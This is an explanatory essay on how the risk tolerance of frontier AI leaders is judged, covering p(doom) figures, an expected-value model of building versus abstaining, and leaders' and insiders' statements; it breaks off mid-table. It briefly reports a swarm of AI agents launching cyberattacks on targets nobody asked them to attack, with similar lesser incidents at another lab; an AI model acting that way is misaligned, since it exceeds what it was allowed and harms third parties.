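# How the Risk Tolerance of Frontier AI Leaders Is Judged, and Why It Matters for Governance

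## What risk tolerance means, and why a probability does not reveal it

The risk tolerance of frontier AI leaders is how much catastrophic risk the heads of the leading AI companies will accept for the gains they expect from building AI. Nobody can observe it directly, so journalists, researchers and regulators infer it from the leaders' statements, insiders' reports about them, and the companies' decisions and written limits.

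Leaders' risk tolerance is hard to infer because what they say seems to conflict with what they do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 10 to 25%, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put his own figure at around 20%, according to Axios' September 2026 explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Both men lead companies that build the kind of AI they warn about. A high estimate and a decision to build do not show that a leader is reckless, as some people conclude, or insincere, as others do, though either may be true of a particular person.

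### Estimates, tolerances and thresholds

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical senses of the word "risk". In one, risk is the probability of an unwanted event. In another, now standard in many disciplines, it is that probability multiplied by a measure of severity, often the number of deaths. A 1% chance of killing a thousand people and a 10% chance of killing a hundred are equal risks in the second sense, because each amounts to ten expected deaths, but in the first sense the latter risk is ten times as large. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the role of severity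 to AI, arguing that people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic, even though an improbable event can be just as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

A risk estimate is how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is. Risk tolerance is how much catastrophic risk a person or company will accept in return for what it expects to gain. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". The *risk tolerance* entry in NIST's security glossary similarly describes it as the level of risk an entity will assume "in order to achieve a potential desired result". Both definitions tie the risk to a reward, so a percentage alone cannot express a tolerance. Someone might accept a 1% chance of disaster for a cure for cancer but refuse the same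 chance for a better search engine. NIST does not prescribe a particular tolerance. It advises developers to halt safely wherever "catastrophic risks are present" until they can manage those risks, but it gives no probability at which a catastrophic risk counts as present.

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk or capability above which a company says it will not proceed without further safeguards. Older industries express these thresholds as probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Frontier labs mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model performance that trigger particular protective measures. These serve as proxies for risk but do not measure it. An outsider can learn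 from a capability threshold when a company promises to act, but not what chance of disaster the company would still accept after acting.

The risk an organisation aims for can differ greatly from the risk its own staff estimate, as it did with the space shuttle. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, NASA's managers told the commission of inquiry that they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recounts that the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA engineers and found that they put the risk at about 1 in 100. Someone who knew only that the shuttles kept flying could not have told whether the managers accepted the engineers' odds or disbelieved them. Accepting those odds would show a high risk tolerance, while disbelieving them would be a bad estimate, which needs a different remedy.

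### What a p(doom) figure leaves out

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The term has no standard definition of catastrophe and no fixed date. Axios notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei giving his range for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which may well include futures that most people survive.

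Press coverage obscures these differences further. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* gave a 50% chance, based on an interview with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. In the interview, Christiano put the chance of doom shortly after human-level AI at "maybe" up to 50/50, and separately put the chance of an AI takeover at something like 10 to 20%. Someone who read only the headline would learn the larger number but not which event it referred to.

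Estimates also differ in the time span they cover and the conditions they assume. Isaac King's 2024 essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several readings of the term: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) or of superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has an even chance of arriving by 2050 and would bring catastrophe in 20% of cases. They can honestly answer 20% when asked about the risk if superintelligence arrives, and 10% when asked how likely it is to arrive by 2050 and bring catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, on the condition that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. *The AI Risk Spectrum*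 (2025) reports a mean estimate among AI researchers of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. Because these two figures rest on different conditions and time spans, one can't be used to check the other.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". That is a reason to treat the figures as rough, though even a rough 10% is far higher than one in a billion.

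The most useful criticism of p(doom) for judging a leader comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and among the most pessimistic writers on the subject. In remarks reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he objects that people with the same number may hold very different models of the world, and that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the chance of catastrophe given that somebody does a particular thing. A chief executive's p(doom) is usually a forecast about AI in general, whoever builds it. Whether that executive's company should build AI depends instead on how likely catastrophe is if the company does and how likely it is if the company does not.

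### Why the decision to build does not settle it either

An alternative to relying on such loose statements is to infer what someone values from what they choose, a method economists call revealed preference. It works well when the chooser knows what each option will bring. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, explains that it breaks down when the chooser is guessing, because the choice then depends on both preferences and expectations, and many combinations of the two produce the same choice.

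Manski's example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that they value fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, combining two aims (maximise their own payoff, or care equally about both players' payoffs) with three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. Four of the six types offer exactly half, including two that are entirely selfish but expect a low offer to be refused.

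His case of students choosing whether to stay in education is closer to the AI problem. A researcher who is wrong about how young people form expectations of their future earnings may conclude that they do not care about earnings. Similarly, an observer who thinks AI is very dangerous, and assumes that a lab's chief executive privately agrees, will take every new model as proof that the executive does not care about the danger, when the executive may think AI is less dangerous than the observer does.

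Manski's solution is to ask people for their probabilities and combine their answers with observations of what they do. A p(doom) figure is a rough answer of this kind, but it provides at best one of the quantities needed to judge risk tolerance.

### A model of the choice

A simple model makes the missing quantities explicit. In it, a catastrophe has value 0, a good future without the company's work has value 1, and a good future with that work has value 1 + *b*. The term *b* is the extra value the leader sees in the company's taking part, which might come from faster medical research, a better-behaved product than a rival would have sold, profit, or a place in history. The probability of catastrophe is *p* if the company builds and *q*, the counterfactual risk, if it does not.

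Building has an expected value of (1 − *p*)(1 + *b*), and abstaining has an expected value of 1 − *q*. A leader who goes by expected value therefore prefers to build when

(1 − *p*)(1 + *b*) > 1 − *q*,

which rearranges to *b* > (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose a leader believes that *p* is 25%. If *q* is 0, because the world would be safe if the company closed, the condition becomes 0.75 × (1 + *b*) > 1, so *b* must exceed one third. The company's work must make a good future more than a third better to justify a one-in-four chance of losing everything. If *q* is also 25%, because competitors would build the same thing with the same care, the factor 0.75 cancels from both sides and any positive *b* is enough. If *q* is 30%, because the leader thinks competitors are more careless, the condition is 0.75 × (1 + *b*) > 0.70, which holds for any *b* above about −0.07. The leader would then build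 even if the company's work made a good future slightly worse, because taking part lowers the risk by five percentage points.

All three leaders say "25%" and all three build. The first may be hopeful, with a large *b* because they expect AI to cure diseases and end poverty, or reckless, with an equally large *b* because they expect a private prize and give little thought to anyone else. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. The leader with *q* at 30% thinks rivals are worse, and so regards building as the cautious course.

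Public arguments about rivals are common, and some could belong to more than one term. Amodei has written that "we should arm democracies with AI", a line that Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes and attacks. He could mean that a catastrophe is more likely if autocracies develop advanced AI first, which raises *q*, or that a future led by democracies would be better, which raises *b*. An outsider would need different evidence to test each meaning.

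The model also gives the highest *p* that a leader would accept, which is (*b* + *q*) / (1 + *b*). If *b* is one third, this ceiling is 25% when *q* is 0 and about 44% when *q* is 25%. The leader's values are the same in both cases, and only their belief about competitors differs. A leader's willingness to run a large total risk is therefore weak evidence of a large appetite for risk. The added risk, *p* minus *q*, compared with the expected gain, is a better guide.

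That makes *q* the most convenient term for a leader to exaggerate, and it is hard to check. Labs already reason similarly when they assess "marginal risk", the difference a model makes relative to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that baselines vary between companies and are sometimes competitors' models, so the absolute level of danger can rise across the industry unnoticed. *q* also describes what happens if only one company abstains. It could be 25% for each of five labs considered separately and close to zero if all five stopped together.

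Imprecise estimates leave even more room for interpretation. With *q* at 0, a leader whose *p* is 10% needs *b* above roughly 0.11, while one whose *p* is 25% needs *b* above roughly 0.33. A stated range of 10 to 25% is compatible with either threshold.

### Whose loss it is

The values in the model have so far been the leader's own. That is good enough for many business decisions, because the people who would bear the losses have chosen to take the risk. An entrepreneur who puts her savings into a venture that will probably fail is risking her own money, and investors who join her have accepted the odds.

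Catastrophic risk from AI is imposed on people who did not agree to it. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that societal risks tend to be involuntary, while individual risks, such as those of a fatty diet, are more a matter of choice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) rejects the comparison with a new drug and its side effects, arguing that the danger from AI is global rather than localised. According to *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024), many philosophers hold that people have a right not to be put at risk of harm by others, although attempts to define this right run into notorious puzzles.

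A lab's chief executive has different interests from the public, because the gains from building are shared far less evenly than the losses. The executive would die in an extinction event along with everybody else, but that rules out only the crudest kind of carelessness. Suppose *p* is 25% and *q* is 10%, so that building makes sense for anyone whose *b* exceeds 0.20. An executive who counts a fortune and lasting fame might have a *b* of 0.5, while a bystander who expects slightly better software and a less secure job might have a *b* of 0.05. These numbers are invented, but they show that the executive, who makes the decision, and the bystander can agree on every probability, reason correctly, and reach opposite answers.

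The two may also disagree about what counts as a loss. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, claims that a large fraction of people in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the goal is to maximise total wellbeing, and that some might risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful machines. People with such values might give a score well above 0 to an outcome that most people would score at 0. The commentary is a polemic, and a claim about employees in general is not evidence of what any particular chief executive wants. But it does identify an unstated assumption in the model, that everyone agrees on which futures are bad.

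To tell whether a leader is reckless, hopeful or afraid of rivals, an observer therefore has to learn what the leader believes about *p* and *q*, what gain makes up *b*, and how much weight the leader gives to losses that fall on others. Public statements are mainly evidence about *p*. Employees' accounts, court records and private remarks help to test whether those statements are sincere and which gains the leader has in mind. Safety frameworks, the companies' published policies on dangerous capabilities, state the limits a company says it accepts. A delayed release or an abandoned product can be a costly signal, meaning one too expensive for an insincere leader to be likely to send. Evidence about *q* is scarcer. Some of the best comes from conditional pauses, which are offers to slow or stop only if named competitors or states do the same, because a leader who builds only for fear of rivals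 should be willing to make such an offer and keep it.

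## What the leaders have said about the chance of catastrophe

The heads of three frontier labs signed the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about extinction that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. The signatories called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed, but Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023).

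The sentence contains no probability, date or cause. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both honestly sign it, because even a 1% chance of everyone dying is serious enough to rank beside a pandemic. The signatories' risk tolerance can't be inferred from the statement either, because it calls for reducing the risk without specifying how much would be acceptable after they have done what they can.

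### The leaders' statements in order

Individual remarks are more informative, but critics and defenders can easily quote only the ones that suit their argument. Altman, for example, has said both that AI will probably end the world and that he doesn't think we will all go extinct. Readers can avoid this problem by collecting a person's statements, with their dates and settings, before interpreting any of them.

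The journalist Garrison Lovely has published a compilation of this kind, and most of the earlier entries in the table below come from it. It concentrates on the heads of the big technology companies, whose views the press had covered less than those of the specialist labs' leaders, but it also follows Altman and Amodei over several years. The entries for September 2026 come from NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, which reproduces a CNN interview with Amodei and several posts on X, and from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

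| Speaker and date | Setting | What they said | Event meant | Time span or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2015 | Personal blog | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Extinction | None | Lovely |
| Altman, June 2015 | Public remark while co-founding OpenAI | "AI will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world" | End of the world | None | Lovely |
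| Zuckerberg, 2016 | Interview | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | AI takeover | Machines will serve humans "unless we really mess something up" | Lovely |
| Altman, January 2023 | Question-and-answer session | "Lights out for all of us" | The worst case | None | Lovely |
| Pichai, April 2023 | CBS's *60 Minutes* | The downside is that "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing" | Loss of control | "At some point" | Lovely |
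| Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Reducing the risk "should be a global priority" | Extinction | None | IT Brew |
| Amodei, October 2023 | Podcast | "Somewhere between 10 to 25%" | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None | Lovely |
| Altman, by November 2023 | Interview shortly before his brief removal from OpenAI | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Extinction | None | Lovely |
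| Zuckerberg, April 2024 | Interview | Nothing in development is "really in the ballpark of those types of risks" | "More existential" risks | The next year | Lovely |
| Amodei, November 2024 | Interview | "We should measure for risks as they come up" | He declines to give a p(doom) | None | Lovely |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Essay | A swarm of AI agents could become capable of "taking over the entire internet" | Potentially hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 6 to 12 months, if capabilities grow and misalignment stays similar | Amodei |
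| Amodei, September 2026 | CNN interview | "Some chance that things will go wrong", but "not all that high" | The question was whether AI could kill humans | Depends on the path the industry takes | NDTV |
| Altman, September 2026 | Post on X | "We need to pace the frontier" | None named | None | NDTV |
| Musk, September 2026 | Post on X | "Dario is right" | The dangers in Amodei's essay | None | NDTV |

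Amodei's 2023 range is the only percentage in the table, though Musk has also given a figure of around 20%. The two statements with the most precise time spans concern either a smaller harm than catastrophe or the very near future. Amodei's forecast about the internet specifies an event, a deadline and a condition, so anyone can check it by late 2027, but the event is economic damage. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, spoke only about the next year. Someone deeply worried about the 2030s could have agreed with him, although his 2016 answer suggests that he did not share that worry.

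Hassabis has given much less evidence of his view. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) records that he signed the 2023 statement, as did DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) reports that he backed Amodei's proposals for slower development. Neither act shows what probability he assigns to catastrophe.

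Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, spoke to *60 Minutes* about losing control of a technology that he expected to become "far more capable than anything we've ever seen before". The presenter's voice-over then limited "control" to disinformation and fake images. Lovely includes both Pichai's words and the voice-over, but a listener cannot tell whether the presenter was summarising Pichai's next sentence or guessing. By February 2025 Pichai was describing missing out as the biggest risk of AI, according to an Observer article that the Future of Life Institute cites.

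### Where the 25% came from

Reports differ on the source of Amodei's 25% estimate. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, attributed it to his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios says he gave the figure to Axios in 2025.

The essay is an unlikely source for the 25% figure. Near the start of *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei warns that nothing in it "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". His chapter on loss of control calls misaligned AI "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening" but doesn't give the probability. Axios' account is more plausible, since 25% is the top of a range he had already used, but it doesn't describe the first time he gave the estimate. He gave the full range on a podcast in October 2023 and introduced it with "I think I've often said", so that was not the first time either.

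The older version is also more informative. In 2023 Amodei said the range covered failure of the model itself, misuse by people, organisations or states, conflict between them, and a society that cannot cope. Without that list, readers may mistake 25% for his estimate of the chance that a rogue AI will kill everyone.

### Altman's changing emphasis

In his 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, but he then wrote that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were "more certain to happen". He ranked AI first because it could kill every human, while a virus would be unlikely to. His claim was about severity as much as probability, so it doesn't show that he thought doom likely. In his remark from June 2015, he did call the end of the world likely, and then added "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Lovely calls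 some of his talk on the subject glib, and Altman delivered this line as a joke, which makes it weak evidence of a considered estimate.

Sam Altman's tone softened during 2023. In January he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In May, under oath before a Senate committee, he answered a similar question without mentioning extinction, although he signed the statement on extinction risk from AI later that month. By November he said the world was heading towards "the best world ever".

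Comparing what a leader tells different audiences can show whether the statements conflict or only differ in emphasis. In May 2023, Altman urged Congress to regulate AI. That same month Humanloop, a company that makes tools for AI developers, summarised a conversation in which he said that existing models were not dangerous and that regulating or banning them would be a big mistake. Humanloop later replaced the post with a notice saying it had removed the content at OpenAI's request. Lovely finds these positions consistent, since Altman wanted rules for future models, not current ones. Even so, senators and developers got different impressions of how much regulation he wanted soon.

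Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a reporter for a *New Yorker* profile that he had never worried about AI, and compared it to a microwave oven. But in a talk reported in the same profile, he described "doomsday" AIs that learn and act by themselves, and said that no AI should learn without a human in the loop.

In December 2024 Altman put the danger further off, telling the *New York Times*' DealBook summit that many of the safety concerns "don't come at the AGI moment" and that a long stretch would separate AGI from superintelligence. He could have said this sincerely while still believing everything in the 2015 blog post, which was about superhuman intelligence. The new position also suited OpenAI commercially. Lovely, citing *New York Times* reporting, describes a contract clause under which Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI's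 board declared that the company had built AGI. A company can declare AGI sooner if AGI is only a modest milestone. OpenAI therefore had an incentive to describe AGI this way, though this does not show that the incentive influenced what Altman said.

Altman's 2025 essay had a reassuring title, *The Gentle Singularity*. On 12 September 2026, he wrote on X that he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace the frontier, meaning to slow the most advanced AI development so that safety work can keep up. He added that this had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He named no event or probability, and Lovely's compilation contains no percentage from him. His public mood has clearly changed, but his statements don't show whether his risk estimate has changed, or by how much.

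In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (December 2024), Lovely attributes the earlier softening mainly to new pressures from investors, lawyers and regulators. He concedes that the founders may also have changed their minds as they watched the technology develop. He would bet that what they said a decade ago was close to their real views at the time. That is reasonable, because Altman had no AI company to protect in February 2015, but what he said then is much weaker evidence of what he believes now.

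### Amodei's right and wrong paths

Amodei's statements about how fast AI should advance reversed within two years. In November 2024, he said that he had never liked the term p(doom). He then argued for collecting the economic benefits while measuring risks with minimal disruption, and said that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". In September 2026, he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models.

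Amodei attributes the change to two events. He says that AI began to speed up the development of its own successors around the summer of 2026. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

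This explanation is more believable because Amodei had said something like it beforehand. In January 2026 he wrote that much more significant action might become warranted, depending on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He then pointed to such evidence and changed his position. The weakness of this rule is that he decides when the evidence is strong enough.

On 12 September CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill humans and how likely that was. Cooper mentioned Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic with a public warning. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that one of Coxon's former colleagues had given a figure of more than 10%. Amodei replied that he used to give "unconditional probabilities" because they were easy to express, but that a 10% chance "sounds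 like it's a roll of the dice". He now prefers to say that the future "forks into different paths", with a very low chance of disaster on the right path and a higher one on the wrong path. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* prints his answer in almost the same words.

The reframing meets Yudkowsky's objection to p(doom) by making the risk depend on what people do. It also explains how a person can be frightened and hopeful at once without contradiction. If *r* is the chance that the industry takes the right path, the overall risk is

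*r* × (risk on the right path) + (1 − *r*) × (risk on the wrong path).

If, for illustration, the risk is 2% on the right path and 40% on the wrong one, an overall risk of 10% implies about a 79% chance that the industry takes the right path, and an overall risk of 25% implies about a 39% chance. A pessimist who accepts the 2% and the 40% but gives the industry only a 10% chance of taking the right path would put the overall risk at 36%. That pessimist would share Amodei's view of the technology but disagree with him about how companies and governments will act.

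Amodei, however, gives none of the three quantities. He told CNN that the risk on the wrong path "could be even higher" than 10%. That weekend he told CBS it was "very high", as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports. Either phrase could mean 30% or 90%. His old range was vague about the event, but readers could compare it with someone else's range or with his own a year later. They can't do that with "very low" and "very high". Nor can they tell whether "not all that high" means that his overall estimate has fallen since 2023.

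Observers also have no clear way to tell which path the industry is on. Whether the next few years go well or badly, Amodei can attribute the result to the path the industry chose. His claim is testable only if the right path is described in advance, which his essay does in part. He proposes that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that labs in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Observers can check whether these things happen. By mid-September, Anthropic had committed to the first and Altman had promised to match it. When discussing a worldwide speed limit with CBS, Amodei said, "I don't know if it's possible." This suggests that he is far from sure of *r*, the quantity that most affects the overall figure.

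He also told CNN that if "we" go too slowly, the wrong people will control the technology, and the probability of disaster again becomes very high. By his account, the right speed lies between two dangerous extremes, but he has not said where either limit is.

Even with exact numbers for the right and the wrong path, Amodei's comparison would not show whether Anthropic should build AI. His "we" means the whole industry, and at times the whole world. In both paths Anthropic is still building, so neither gives the risk if it were not.

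Amodei said in the interview that Coxon "wasn't calling out to us" but to an industry that was moving too fast, and that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company. But in the post announcing his resignation, which NDTV Profit reproduces, Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", which Amodei did not mention.

### What the statements reveal about tolerance

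Most of these remarks, which span more than ten years, concern only how likely a disaster is. None of the leaders in the table names a probability of catastrophe that he would accept, or one at which he would stop. This omission is striking, given that Amodei has been willing to put the chance of disaster at 25%.

Some statements do bear on risk tolerance, because they weigh the danger against something else. One of the clearest comes from a 2016 interview in which Zuckerberg compared people who worry about AI with someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might crash. He argued that nobody would have built a plane if people had "focused on safety first". He was recommending that developers build first and make the technology safe along the way. He also thought the risk was remote, so the remark does not show that he would say the same about a 10% chance of extinction. The analogy fails in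 that case, because people can learn from a plane crash but nobody would be left to learn from extinction.

Amodei has said more about the reasons to build AI despite the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He told CBS News that a complete ban on superintelligence would mean giving up medical cures, which "doesn't sit right with me", and that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway. In the earlier model, the cures add to the gain, *b*, and development by other countries adds to the counterfactual risk, *q*. Amodei does not say how much risk these two considerations would justify.

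The essay comes close to stating how much delay Amodei would accept to reduce risk. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used it well, and he is evidently willing to wait that long for the benefits. But he proposes the delay as part of a coordinated plan under which companies would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he does not say what he would give up if the others refused. When CBS asked whether Anthropic would stop releasing more advanced models, he answered "It doesn't mean that", and said that each generation needs proper testing. This answer is the most direct evidence of his risk tolerance in his interviews that weekend, because it shows that he intends to keep releasing models at his present risk estimate, whatever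 it is.

A leader may also say that the decision should not be his. In November 2025, Amodei told *60 Minutes* that a handful of AI leaders, including himself, should not be in charge of the technology's future (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). In September 2026, Amodei repeated to CBS that it was strange for a private company to be building it. These claims are about who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and a leader with a very high or very low risk tolerance could make them.

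### Whether the warnings are marketing

Lawyers and historians give extra weight to a statement against interest, meaning one that harms the speaker, because people seldom invent claims that hurt them. Warnings about one's own product seem to be a clear example, but many critics argue that they do an AI company no harm.

Phillips (2026) argues that AI companies talk about catastrophe because they are selling a story of revolutionary power, whereas Ford's chief executive does not advertise a new pickup truck by saying how many people it will kill. In his view, a product that makes life slightly easier cannot justify a trillion-dollar valuation, but one that might destroy humanity can, since whoever controls it "controls the future". He adds that investors can ignore the downside because their losses will not matter if the world ends. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* had earlier called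 Altman's warnings "apocalyptic AI marketing". O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, also sees a political benefit, because if superintelligence is inevitable and only its makers can keep it safe, the public has to trust them. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay partly as a "positioning statement" that presents Anthropic as the one company openly worried about a gold rush it is helping to lead.

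Another version of the argument is that leaders who talk about future extinction may persuade governments to write rules that established labs can meet and newcomers cannot, or to put off rules on the harms AI is causing today. Lovely notes that critics on the left popularized arguments of this kind and that the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance later took up variants of them.

Lovely replies that if talk of extinction served the industry's interests, the companies with the most to gain should be promoting it most. When he wrote, nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms, but among their leaders he found only Musk saying explicitly that AI threatens human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Nvidia's chief executive gave no explicit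 warning of extinction either, though the company's market value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Lovely also observes that Altman and Amodei softened their warnings as their companies grew, when they should have strengthened them if the warnings were successful advertising.

The first observation refutes the idea of an industry-wide conspiracy, but it is weaker evidence against Phillips' narrower claim. Nvidia sells chips to customers who already want them, and Amazon had a huge business before it had any AI to sell. A young lab that needed billions of dollars before it had much revenue might have benefited from a story about world-changing power that would have embarrassed Amazon. The second observation is consistent with founders being either sincere or cynical, because sincere founders may grow quieter under pressure from lawyers and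 investors, and cynical ones may drop a sales pitch they no longer need. Lovely himself remarks that if the companies ever needed doomsday fears to attract investors and engineers, "they definitely don't anymore".

What the leaders did about their reputations is better evidence, because people do not usually work hard to shed a label that is making them money. In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay on how well AI could turn out, partly to answer people who saw him as a "doomer". In July 2025 he went on the Big Technology Podcast, where the host introduced him as there to "fire back at those who call him a doomer", according to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2025).

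The companies' records on regulation differ. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. Altman had earlier threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union if its rules became too onerous, though he soon withdrew the threat. A company trying to capture its regulators would not normally fight the regulation. Altman's 2023 position that rules should apply to future models but not existing ones does fit the charge of delay. Amodei supported transparency laws in California and New York, and in his January 2026 essay he says that Anthropic worked to exempt smaller companies from them, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush small competitors. His September proposal is more open to suspicion because he asks governments to require other frontier labs to accept the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has already promised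 to admit. He also wants official support for limits on progress that rival companies might not be able to agree on lawfully by themselves.

Newport argues in *Dear AI Companies* that the companies deserve condemnation whether or not they believe their own warnings. If they do, they must stop at once and use every resource to stop the other labs too. If they do not, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. The first part of this argument overlooks leaders who think that stopping alone would raise the risk. It is harder for those leaders to reject Newport's demand that they also work to stop the other labs. By that standard, Amodei's 2024 remark that slowing down was the last thing he wanted looks bad, and his 2026 essay looks considerably better. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, does not believe that the labs mean what they say about slowing down,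 and calls one lab's conditional support for a slowdown "zero calorie fantasy fluff".

The events of 2026 fit neither account neatly. The warnings became more urgent, although on Lovely's pattern they should have kept softening as the companies grew. This counts against the pattern as a general rule, but the new warnings followed new evidence of danger, which is consistent with his view that the founders' fears are mostly real. They also followed intense public pressure, including a post by Coxon that drew more than 150 million views, so a leader protecting his company's image might have spoken up then too.

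What the leaders admitted is hard to explain as marketing. A leader who says that AI in general could end the world may be advertising its power, but one who says that his own company's systems have misbehaved is telling customers that the product is unreliable. Amodei wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic. He also told CBS that "for too long the industry lied" about the existence of risks, although this accusation may mostly damage his competitors.

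On the day he endorsed Amodei's call, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go ahead with its planned stock market debut in 2026, NDTV reports. He said the company had work to do on "safety and alignment" and on how industry and governments could cooperate. A company that was using fear to sell shares would be unlikely to cite that fear as a reason to delay the sale. But companies postpone listings for many reasons, and they might prefer to cite safety rather than weak demand or unready accounts.

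## What employees, court records and private remarks add

A chief executive who speaks in public addresses customers, investors, regulators and staff at once, and a careless sentence may upset any of them. The same person has fewer listeners to please when talking to a colleague, so private remarks, internal emails and sworn testimony can correct the public record. But executives may tailor what they say in private too. At a company whose staff joined because they worry about AI, an executive may call the technology terrifying to fit in, or try to get a team to work late by telling them they are deciding humanity's fate. Outsiders also seldom hear such remarks directly, so they depend on the person who passes them on.

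### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, US time, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reproduces his claim that many of their executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private.

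Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Coxon expanded on his posts in several interviews, including one with Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and others summarised in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. The table separates what each man could observe from what he concludes.

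| Speaker | What he could observe | What he infers or predicts | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
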